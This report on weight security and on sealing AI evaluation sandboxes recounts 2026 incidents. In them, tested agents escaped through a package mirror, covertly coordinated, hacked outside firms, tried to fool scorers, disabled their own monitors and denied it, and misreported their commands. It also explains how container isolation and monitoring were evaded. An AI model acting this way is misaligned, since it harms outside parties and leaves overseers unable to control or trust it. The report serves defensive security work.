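4. If both are right, it sends the encrypted weights. The accelerator blocks the host computer from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
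5. The accelerator encrypts its results again before it gives the host access to them.

Someone with full control of the host, such as the inference operator from the role matrix, should then see only encrypted data. Attestation does not show that the approved software is free of flaws, and the developer still has to trust the company that made the chip.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, the chips on sale when they wrote the draft did not fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the memory barrier and the software check depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that area could also undermine the accelerator's protection. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator alone to control both. Commercial designs are also not designed to resist physical attacks, although weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during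 a calculation.

The third gap is that a chip may check that each operation is approved, but a compromised host could still combine approved operations in a way that reveals protected data. One remedy, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, has the chip's software check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from the chip maker, but it could complicate the developer's software.

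Chip makers must build in most of these features before they finish a design, so a developer cannot add them to accelerators it already owns. The draft lists the availability of suitable chips in time as an open question. Even a perfect chip would send out answers, so a developer that relies on confidential computing also needs to limit or check what leaves.

### What developers say they run

Anthropic reported in May 2025 introducing "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of ASL-3. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. Anthropic described the controls as more experimental than its other new measures, most of which followed established practice.

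Anthropic did not publish the limits. It wrote that it expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting limits had already helped by forcing Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also saw the controls as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, if that became necessary. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic promised to keep improving the egress controls, among other measures.

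Anthropic has since set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. This fits the direction it described in 2025, but these clusters do not necessarily have a lower cap. Keri Warr, a member of its security staff, is also an author of the two studies of output verification and the study of compression. This shows that the company is interested in these methods but does not establish that it uses them on its public service.

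OpenAI has listed egress restrictions among its protections for unreleased weights. The term can mean limits on where data can go, how much can leave, or both, but only a limit on volume gives the protection calculated above. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, though according to its acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Other developers may have similar limits without announcing them. Carlucci and colleagues included egress bandwidth controls among the safeguards they assumed a typical developer has, but warned that some companies may not have them. Where their analysis depended on a control that outsiders could not verify, they said the developer should disclose it.

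## How is an evaluation environment sealed off, and what makes that hard?

A cap on outbound data protects weights because the files are so large, but it does little to contain an agent under test, which may need to send only a few kilobytes to break into another company's server. Evaluators therefore have to limit which systems the agent's commands can reach, and they have to set those limits again for every run.

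### Six layers around a command

Programs get files, memory and network connections by sending requests to the kernel. The lightest sandboxes restrict some of those requests, while the heaviest keep the agent's code off the host.

| Layer | Shared with the host | What one flaw could expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files or services the rules leave open | The host | Almost no delay, but someone must write rules for each program |
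| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Quick to start; staff must patch the kernel and the container software |
| Container with a filtered kernel | A smaller part of the kernel | The host, if the flaw is in the part that remains | Slows programs that make many requests, and some won't run |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and a few virtual devices | The host and every sandbox on it, if the flaw is in the hypervisor | More memory, and a second kernel to patch |
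| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and more virtual devices | The same | Slower to start, with a whole operating system to maintain |
| Separate hardware | Network and management equipment | That machine, and whatever its network can reach | Idle machines and slow resets |

The rows are not a strict ranking. A full virtual machine imitates more devices than a small one, so it has more code in which an agent might find a flaw, but evaluators need the full version when a test requires Windows or a complete desktop. With separate hardware, an agent that controls the physical machine might alter its firmware, the built-in software that starts it. That change could survive a reinstallation, whereas staff can delete a virtual machine.

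According to a University of Cambridge guide to a product that runs AI agents in small virtual machines, the agent can see its own project's files but not the host's other files, running programs or secrets. When a user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host.

Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, supports containers, virtual machines and restricted processes as sandboxes. Its "local" setting provides no sandbox. Inspect checks that the container system is recent enough to work, but leaves security updates to the evaluator. AISI warns against relying on a container's ordinary user account to restrain a hostile model, since a capable one may gain administrator rights inside the container. For high-risk tests, AISI offers a plugin that uses full virtual machines.

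### How well containers hold

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks included a deliberate, publicly known weakness. The containers ran inside virtual machines, so an agent that got out still faced another barrier. To succeed, the agent had to read a secret file on the virtual machine. It was told to escape, but not which weakness was present. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

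GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, escaped in about half of their runs and never solved the two hardest groups of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five tries. It could use 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the earlier models, which may explain part of the improvement. An attacker could also buy that many tokens, though, and many of the original runs cost only about a dollar.

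These results show that one known mistake may be enough to let an agent escape a container. Every container in the benchmark had a flaw, so the results do not show that agents can escape one that is fully updated and correctly configured. Mistakes are easy to make, however. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the secret file, two of which relied on unchanged default login details.

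In all 14 runs that Mythos Preview failed, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent damaged it. Evaluators often restart a crashed sandbox automatically. When testing a capable agent, they should treat a crash as a possible escape attempt and check the record before restarting.

The study did not test hypervisor escapes. It cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum and to run the agent in a container inside the virtual machine. The container removes network access and privileges that the agent doesn't need. The agent then has to escape the container before it can attack the hypervisor with full control of the virtual machine.

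### How much network a test needs

One way to seal off an evaluation environment is to give it no connection to outside networks. This suits tests in which the agent can work from supplied files, such as solving programming problems or analysing software. It can also suit tests in which the agent attacks a fictional company, because the simulated machines can share an isolated internal network.

The defaults in AISI's Inspect software make it easy to open the network by accident. If an evaluator supplies no configuration file for the containers, Inspect generates one that blocks all network access. A custom file replaces the generated one completely, and the container system allows outbound internet connections by default. An evaluator who writes a file only to give the agent more memory therefore also gives it internet access, unless the file includes the line that blocks it.

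Many software tasks need packages or documentation, and staff can download local copies of these in advance. Web browsing tests can use saved websites. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access. They can use only a cache of web content, and only when a specific task needs it. Staff should fill such a cache beforehand, as they would a package mirror.

Some tests need an **allowlist** because they depend on an outside service that staff cannot copy, such as a commercial database. The list should name the narrowest possible destination, since a large site may hold much more than the test requires. ComplexDiscovery reports that an overly broad allowlist let Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model fetch benchmark answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each permitted service can also provide an indirect route to other services.

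**Monitored internet access** suits tests of open-ended research, or of how an agent handles malicious text on real websites. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement by Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, argues that some cyber tests need it too, because real attackers use the internet. Without it, a test might understate what a model can do, and the developer might release the model with weak safeguards.

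That argument is good for tasks such as researching a target from public sources, but weaker where the agent only needs tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes unsanctioned actions by agents in July 2026, AISI had allowed internet access partly so that agents could download tools, which staff can often supply in advance. Evaluators could also split a test into online research by an agent without offensive tools and a later offline attack that uses the findings. This would miss attacks in which the agent has to alternate between research and attack. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

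Sealing a sandbox more tightly can also make the test less informative. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent worked out that it was in a test, and AISI notes that an empty environment can be a clue. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide its abilities. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic without connecting it to the outside by adding invented files, colleagues and web pages, though this takes effort.

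### Keeping one run from helping another

Inspect gives each test item its own sandbox, so an agent normally can't change another agent's machine. However, two machines aren't fully isolated from each other if both can write to the same place.

Suppose run A and run B attempt the same task, each on a new virtual machine with no connection to the other. Both save their results in one shared folder:

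```
run A  --->  shared folder  <---  run B
```

Run A gets stuck and saves a note with what it tried and a password it found. Run B reads the note and continues from there. Run B's score then reflects the work of both runs. If each run had a budget of five million tokens, the evaluator has in effect tested an agent with up to ten million.

Sharing also makes an escape more likely. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each has a 10 percent chance of occurring in any given run. Without sharing, all three must occur in the same run, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. With sharing, they can occur in different runs.

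| Number of runs | Chance of an escape, separate folders | Chance of an escape, shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Real runs are less independent than this, but the example still shows why evaluators cannot judge a sandbox by testing one agent in it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package service that many runs could write to.

Evaluators can isolate runs from one another by giving each its own folder, package mirror, database and credentials, which no other run can read or write. Folders on the host need particular care because, as AISI notes, an agent with write access to one could change the configuration of later sandboxes and give them more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect therefore blocks such folders unless the evaluator explicitly allows them.

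Starting each run on a new machine does not remove what earlier agents left on the internet. In the tests that AISI reported on, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. After a run with internet access, staff have to find and remove these leftovers before the next run starts.

Information left in the sandbox can also help an agent. AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out as much as it could about where it was running. The sandbox had no outside connection except internal routes to language models. OpenClaw identified AISI and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways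 to recover the same information.

Evaluators also need evidence if something goes wrong, and deleting each machine as soon as its run ends would destroy that evidence. They can first save the logs and a copy of the disk to storage that no agent can reach.

### What tests of dangerous capabilities add

A cyber test often gives a machine full of hacking tools to a model without its usual filters, and tells the model to break in somewhere. If the sandbox has an opening, the agent is already equipped to attack systems outside it.

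Unsolvable tasks add to the danger. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cyber test it was running in July 2026, had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed in their improvised messages. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Some of that difference may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that working longer also made them more likely to participate.

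Evaluators can reduce this risk by running a known solution before the test, as Marchand and colleagues did for each of their tasks. When the task is to find an undiscovered flaw, no known solution exists, so the agent should at least have a way to report that it is stuck. Some risk remains even when a task is solvable. AISI found that faulty prompts had made some of its tasks look impossible to complete within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

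Targets invented for an evaluation can turn out to be real. Irregular checked that the name of a fictional company did not belong to a real one, but missed a little-known website with a matching address. People register new addresses every day, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run. Evaluators can avoid the problem by registering the address themselves or by using endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. However, the reserved endings make it more obvious to the agent that it is in a test.

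### Scope, target checks and a way to stop

A scope statement specifies which systems the agent may attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in tests at Irregular, the prompt for Anthropic's models wrongly stated that they had no internet access and set no limits on where to search. Anthropic thinks a clear scope statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. A useful statement lists the permitted systems, describes the network accurately and tells the agent to stop and report if it reaches anything else.

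Some evidence suggests that instructions help. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions from its public products. The experiments changed both together, so they do not show how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold drop may be too little for a large test. If 2 percent of runs would otherwise attack an outside system, 2 in every 10,000 still would after the drop. Some agents also disregard the limits they are given. According to GitLab, one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions and continued anyway.

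The network therefore also has to enforce the scope, with a filter that allows traffic only to the listed targets. The filter works even if the agent mistakes a real company for a simulated one.

Such a check also makes monitoring easier, because an attempted connection to an address outside the list is suspicious whatever the agent is doing. Ordinary security software is less useful here because it reacts to signs of hacking, which normal runs of a hacking test also produce. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of normal runs, staff would have to examine at least 100 false alarms for each real incident.

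The mechanism for stopping a test should run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't disable it. It should cut off the model, the network and the run's credentials, because programs the model has already started can keep running after the model stops. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a given type or all runs of a given agent. Its staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert, and it is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds.

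An agent can still do a lot in half an hour. For a high-risk test, the filter could suspend a run at its first forbidden connection and leave staff to decide whether to resume it. This would interrupt some harmless runs, but a break-in would be much worse. Before the test, evaluators should trigger the stop on a harmless run and measure how long the last connection takes to close.

### Outside evaluators

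Developers hire outside evaluators because they are independent and can provide test environments that the developers could not build alone. This divides control of a test between two organisations. The evaluator usually runs the sandboxes and their network, while the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off.

At the testing firm Irregular, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

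Sometimes no party takes responsibility for isolating the environment, because each sees only part of the setup. For example, one person may approve a prompt that rules out internet access without testing the network, while another leaves the network open because they believe the test requires it. Nobody will notice the error until someone compares the prompt with the network. There may be little time to do this, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

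Anthropic has decided to approach the fixes as if it alone had been responsible. That is a sensible attitude for each party, but a contract should also name who does what:

| Task | Who does it | How the other party checks |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machines and network | Evaluator | The developer sees the results of a connection test from inside a sandbox |
| Issuing access to the model | Developer | The evaluator keeps the credential outside the sandbox and confirms when it expires |
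| Writing the prompt | Either | The other compares it with the actual network and targets |
| Watching the runs | Evaluator watches connections, developer watches the model's output | Each sends its alarms to the other |
| Stopping the test | Either, without the other's consent | Both take part in a rehearsal |

The developer should keep the model on its own servers and give the evaluator access only through a credential. The developer can then cut off access to the model at any time, but only the evaluator can cut off network access for programs that are already running. Developers may be reluctant to share full transcripts, and evaluators may want to keep their tasks secret from developers. They can still exchange a short list of permitted network destinations and every alarm about a connection to a destination not on the list.

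### A specification for a high-risk test

The following terms would suit a test in which an agent without its usual safeguards attacks the network of an invented company.

- **Machines:** Each run gets a new virtual machine with a container inside it. The hosts have current security updates and hold no weights, staff accounts or other projects.
- **Network:** The agent can reach only the simulated targets and a package mirror that staff filled in advance for that run. Two independent filters enforce this, one at the virtual machine and one on the cluster's network. Name lookups stay inside.
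- **Separation:** No run can read what another run wrote. Each credential belongs to one run and expires when it ends. The credential for the model stays outside the sandbox.
- **Tasks:** Staff have run a known solution where one exists, and the agent can report that it is stuck.
- **Targets:** The evaluator owns every internet address in the scenario or uses reserved ones, and checks company names again before each batch of runs.
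- **Prompt:** It lists the permitted systems, describes the network truthfully and tells the agent to stop if it reaches anything else.
- **Monitoring:** A forbidden connection or a crashed sandbox suspends the run and alerts a named person on duty.
- **Stopping:** The developer and the evaluator can each halt every run. They have rehearsed this and recorded how long it took.
- **Clean-up:** Staff save the logs and disk copies, delete the machines, cancel the credentials and look for anything the agent left elsewhere.
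- **Exceptions:** Anyone who asks for internet access states why a local copy will not do. A senior person outside the test team approves the request for specific runs, and the access ends with them.

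## What went wrong in the evaluation incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models under test reached outside systems from environments run by OpenAI, by a testing partner of Anthropic and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment. Anthropic's models did not have to break out, because a configuration error had left their environment connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access.

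### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each test in its own container without a direct internet connection. Agents could fetch software from an internal package mirror, and in some tests they could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI describes these exceptions as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

The design assumed that the mirror would only supply packages, but it also stored files and had its own internet connection, and many runs used the same credential for it. One run could therefore read what another had written, so the runs were not isolated from each other, even without a software flaw. Reaching the internet from the mirror did require software flaws, and the agents found several.

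The trouble began well before July. The earliest file that OpenAI knows its agents left in the mirror dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on documents stored online. The agent tried and failed to make the mirror fetch them. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the mirror asking others for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using what they had read in it. An OpenAI team saw some of this around that time, but agents kept exchanging notes through June.

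| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the mirror | An alert led staff to a cyber test. They judged that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Used the mirror so heavily that it failed | Staff found the administrator-level compromise and took the mirror offline. |
| 6–7 July | Tried the rebuilt mirror and failed | Staff had removed the shared credential. They resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
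| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and collected credentials | OpenAI did not detect it. |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a breach. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the tests. |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI recognised the link to Hugging Face, then disclosed it publicly. |

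The staff who handled the alert of 27 June worked out that agents in a cyber test were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. But the mirror stayed in service until it failed a week later, so the problem was alert handling more than detection.

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the flaws staff had found but left the mirror with a route to the internet. About 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror went into service, agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through it again. They also found a new way to leave each other messages.

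On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's ordinary network filter blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through the mirror.

At Hugging Face, the agents combined flaws in the company's software with credentials that users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one worker to administrator level across several clusters.

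Other agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face attack, set off the alert of 19 July. These agents found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator rights. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

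Staff linked the incident to Hugging Face the next day, when they found some of its credentials among files that agents had saved on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own breach.

### The scale of the cooperation

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

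OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it into passing tasks that had no solution. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. As METR understands it, hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had not built.

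METR also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated misreported some of the commands the agent had run. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These findings are hard to reconcile, so investigators have reason to check transcripts against network records.

The counts have limits. METR looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. Its datasets missed a small part of the activity. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

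The model responsible for most of the attack was trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and found that agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, and that they sometimes earned rewards for it. A hole in a training environment can therefore do lasting damage, because any habit the model learned from it stays in the weights after staff close the hole.

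OpenAI therefore had to control access to the model as well as to the network. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it, and moved the checkpoints into restricted storage. On 29 July, staff shut down another little-used checkpoint, which they had found only after the 23 July report.

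### OpenAI's rebuild and the second escape

In the first days, OpenAI cut all outbound access from the affected environment and removed the package mirror from it entirely. The architecture it then began to build assumes that an agent may take over any single machine or service. Several of the changes answer a particular failure in July:

- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. In July, agents had got out of a container by attacking the kernel it shared with the host.
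- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster.
- Workloads and compromised services can't change their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents had used stolen credentials to open new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces every supporting service that sandboxes can still reach, so that none can serve as a way around the filters.
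- Staff will be able to halt tests faster, and monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions can page them at any hour.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July while it worked on these controls. On 20 September, an agent got out again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent was searching for information without permission to use the internet, and sent queries to a public chatbot through a name-lookup service. Staff had made much the same mistaken assumption as in July. They had blocked ordinary connections but left a supporting service that could pass messages on.

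OpenAI called this a gap in its controls over network restrictions. It paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had again tested the system with its own attacks. It disclosed the incident within five days, whereas the public learned of the May activity only after the Hugging Face breach. Still, Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. The September case supports his conclusion, at least on network isolation, because the same design flaw had survived a rebuild meant to remove it.

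Further disclosures in October included one about a model that had used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet without permission in June, though only for test tokens with no market value. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, OpenAI said its misalignment monitoring now covered all traffic and would alert staff if a model obtained live internet access.

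Another October disclosure, about agents doing ordinary coding work inside the company, casts some doubt on that assurance. On 3 October, an agent that had instructions not to post on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring off. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, but in either case they had permission to edit the controls used to monitor them.

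### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's models were supposed to work in closed simulations. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and the testing firm Irregular supplied the environment. The environment did not match the prompt, and neither company had checked it well enough to find out. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

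Nobody noticed the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs, the first of them in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything.

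In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

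The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. A fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, supports this objection because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including this one, and the company found them in August only because it was assembling material for METR.

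Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cyber tests, to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others of similar or worse severity.

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, Anthropic had presented the incidents mainly as operational failures, with models attacking real systems that they mistook for part of a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

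A scope statement in the prompt would probably have helped in the Opus 4.7 incident, because the model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A statement alone looks less reliable for Mythos 5. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the models' outputs described the environment as a simulation, which was true this time. But it believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

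Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

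Every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now has to commit to a set of rules:

- By default, the only connection out of the sandbox goes to the model itself, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that each task has a solution.
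- Prompts state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description of the environment may turn out to be wrong.
- A monitor that knows the scope of the test watches each run and ends it if the model leaves that scope.

Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, before the incidents came to light. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. The tests at Irregular ran on separate machines without access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the models could not have accessed the weights. But in the April effort, Anthropic paid more attention to protecting its own systems than to protecting the outside world from its tests. It acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside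 partners.

Models from Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests, as Semafor reported.

### AISI's permitted access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that separation held. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out.

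The assumption that an agent with open internet access would use it only for its task proved wrong. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but credits this more to human vigilance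 than to any technical barrier.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and within about an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This was much quicker than the response at OpenAI, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. Nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself in real time.

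AISI is now adding that kind of monitoring, which can block actions outside the scope of a test. It is also giving its simulated networks the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already have, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI had to decide which parts of the internet a test needs, whereas Anthropic had to find out who had left the connection open.

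### What the published cases cannot show about frequency

The incident rates at Anthropic and AISI don't show how much more dangerous one set of tests was than the other, because the test conditions and counting methods differed. Six of Anthropic's first 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, or about 8 percent, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted failed attempts. Anthropic's total included runs that never used a connection, and its six cases were successful break-ins. AISI's runs also influenced one another, since later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

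Incident counts depend heavily on who has searched, and where. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents as of mid-October, most of them from May or June. Agents may have misbehaved most in those months, or reviewers may have searched those months' records more thoroughly. OpenAI did not identify the wallet incident of 26 June until 25 September, so a count made in August would have missed it, and comparable cases from later months may still be undiscovered in the logs.

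The developer also decides which incidents are worth reporting. In September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI had known about the posts but not disclosed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that neither it nor the field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI has also cautioned that its disclosures do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

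These disclosures also can't be used to rank developers. A company that has published nothing may have isolated its tests well, or it may not have looked for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through its transcripts, and a less diligent company with the same incidents would have had fewer to report. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Calculating a usable incident rate would require the number of runs, the access each one had, the definition of an incident and a measure of how many known cases the search would have missed. The published cases do show that these failures can happen under real working conditions, and that some went unnoticed for months.

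### Breached, absent and permitted

Each kind of failure needs a different first fix. A stronger sandbox would not have helped Anthropic, whose models had an open connection, or AISI, whose sandbox held. A connection test from inside the sandbox would have exposed Anthropic's problem before the first run. OpenAI's environment could have passed the same test in July, because its sandboxes had no direct route out. Finding the indirect route required tracing what the mirror could reach. At AISI, a connection test would only have confirmed the access that the evaluators intended, so the fix had to be limits on destinations and live supervision.

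OpenAI's September case belongs with the breaches, since the network did block ordinary connections, though it needed much less skill than the July attack.

| | Breached isolation: OpenAI, to July | Breached isolation: OpenAI, 20 September | Absent isolation: Anthropic | Permitted access: AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended boundary** | No internet; packages from a mirror | No internet | No internet; fictional targets only | Open internet, for the task only |
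| **Assumption that failed** | The mirror supplies packages and nothing else | Blocking ordinary connections closes every route | The environment matches the prompt | Agents will leave real people and organisations alone |
| **How and when noticed** | Alert on 27 June, but the run continued; link to Hugging Face recognised on 20 July | Disclosed within five days | Search of old transcripts, three to seven months after the earliest cases | General security alert, up to three days after the activity began |
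| **What changed** | Mirror removed, virtual machines, two network layers, faster shutdown | Training paused until OpenAI had closed and retested the gap | Checks before each evaluation, a blocking classifier, rules for partners | Internet access needs a reason; finer network limits and live monitoring |

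## Which assumptions of ordinary enterprise security fail here?

OpenAI's evaluation environment had containers, network filters, an internal package mirror and monitoring, as many well-run software companies do. These enterprise security measures rest on assumptions about who attacks and how. Most of those assumptions are reasonable for a bank or a retailer, but they fail at a company that tests agents and stores the weights of its best models.

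### Trusted services and predictable programs

Most companies trust their internal services more than they trust anything on the internet. Employees run nearly all the programs that contact a package mirror, and an outside attacker would first have to get into the network. Using the same mirror password on every machine therefore saves work at little risk, and a late security update may do no harm.

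In an evaluation environment, the possible attacker is the agent being tested, which starts inside the network and can probe the package mirror from its first command. It is safest to remove the mirror and run no live service in its place. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents should request each package from a person or another agent outside the sandbox. That person or agent would then put the package in a folder that the sandboxed agents can read but not write to.

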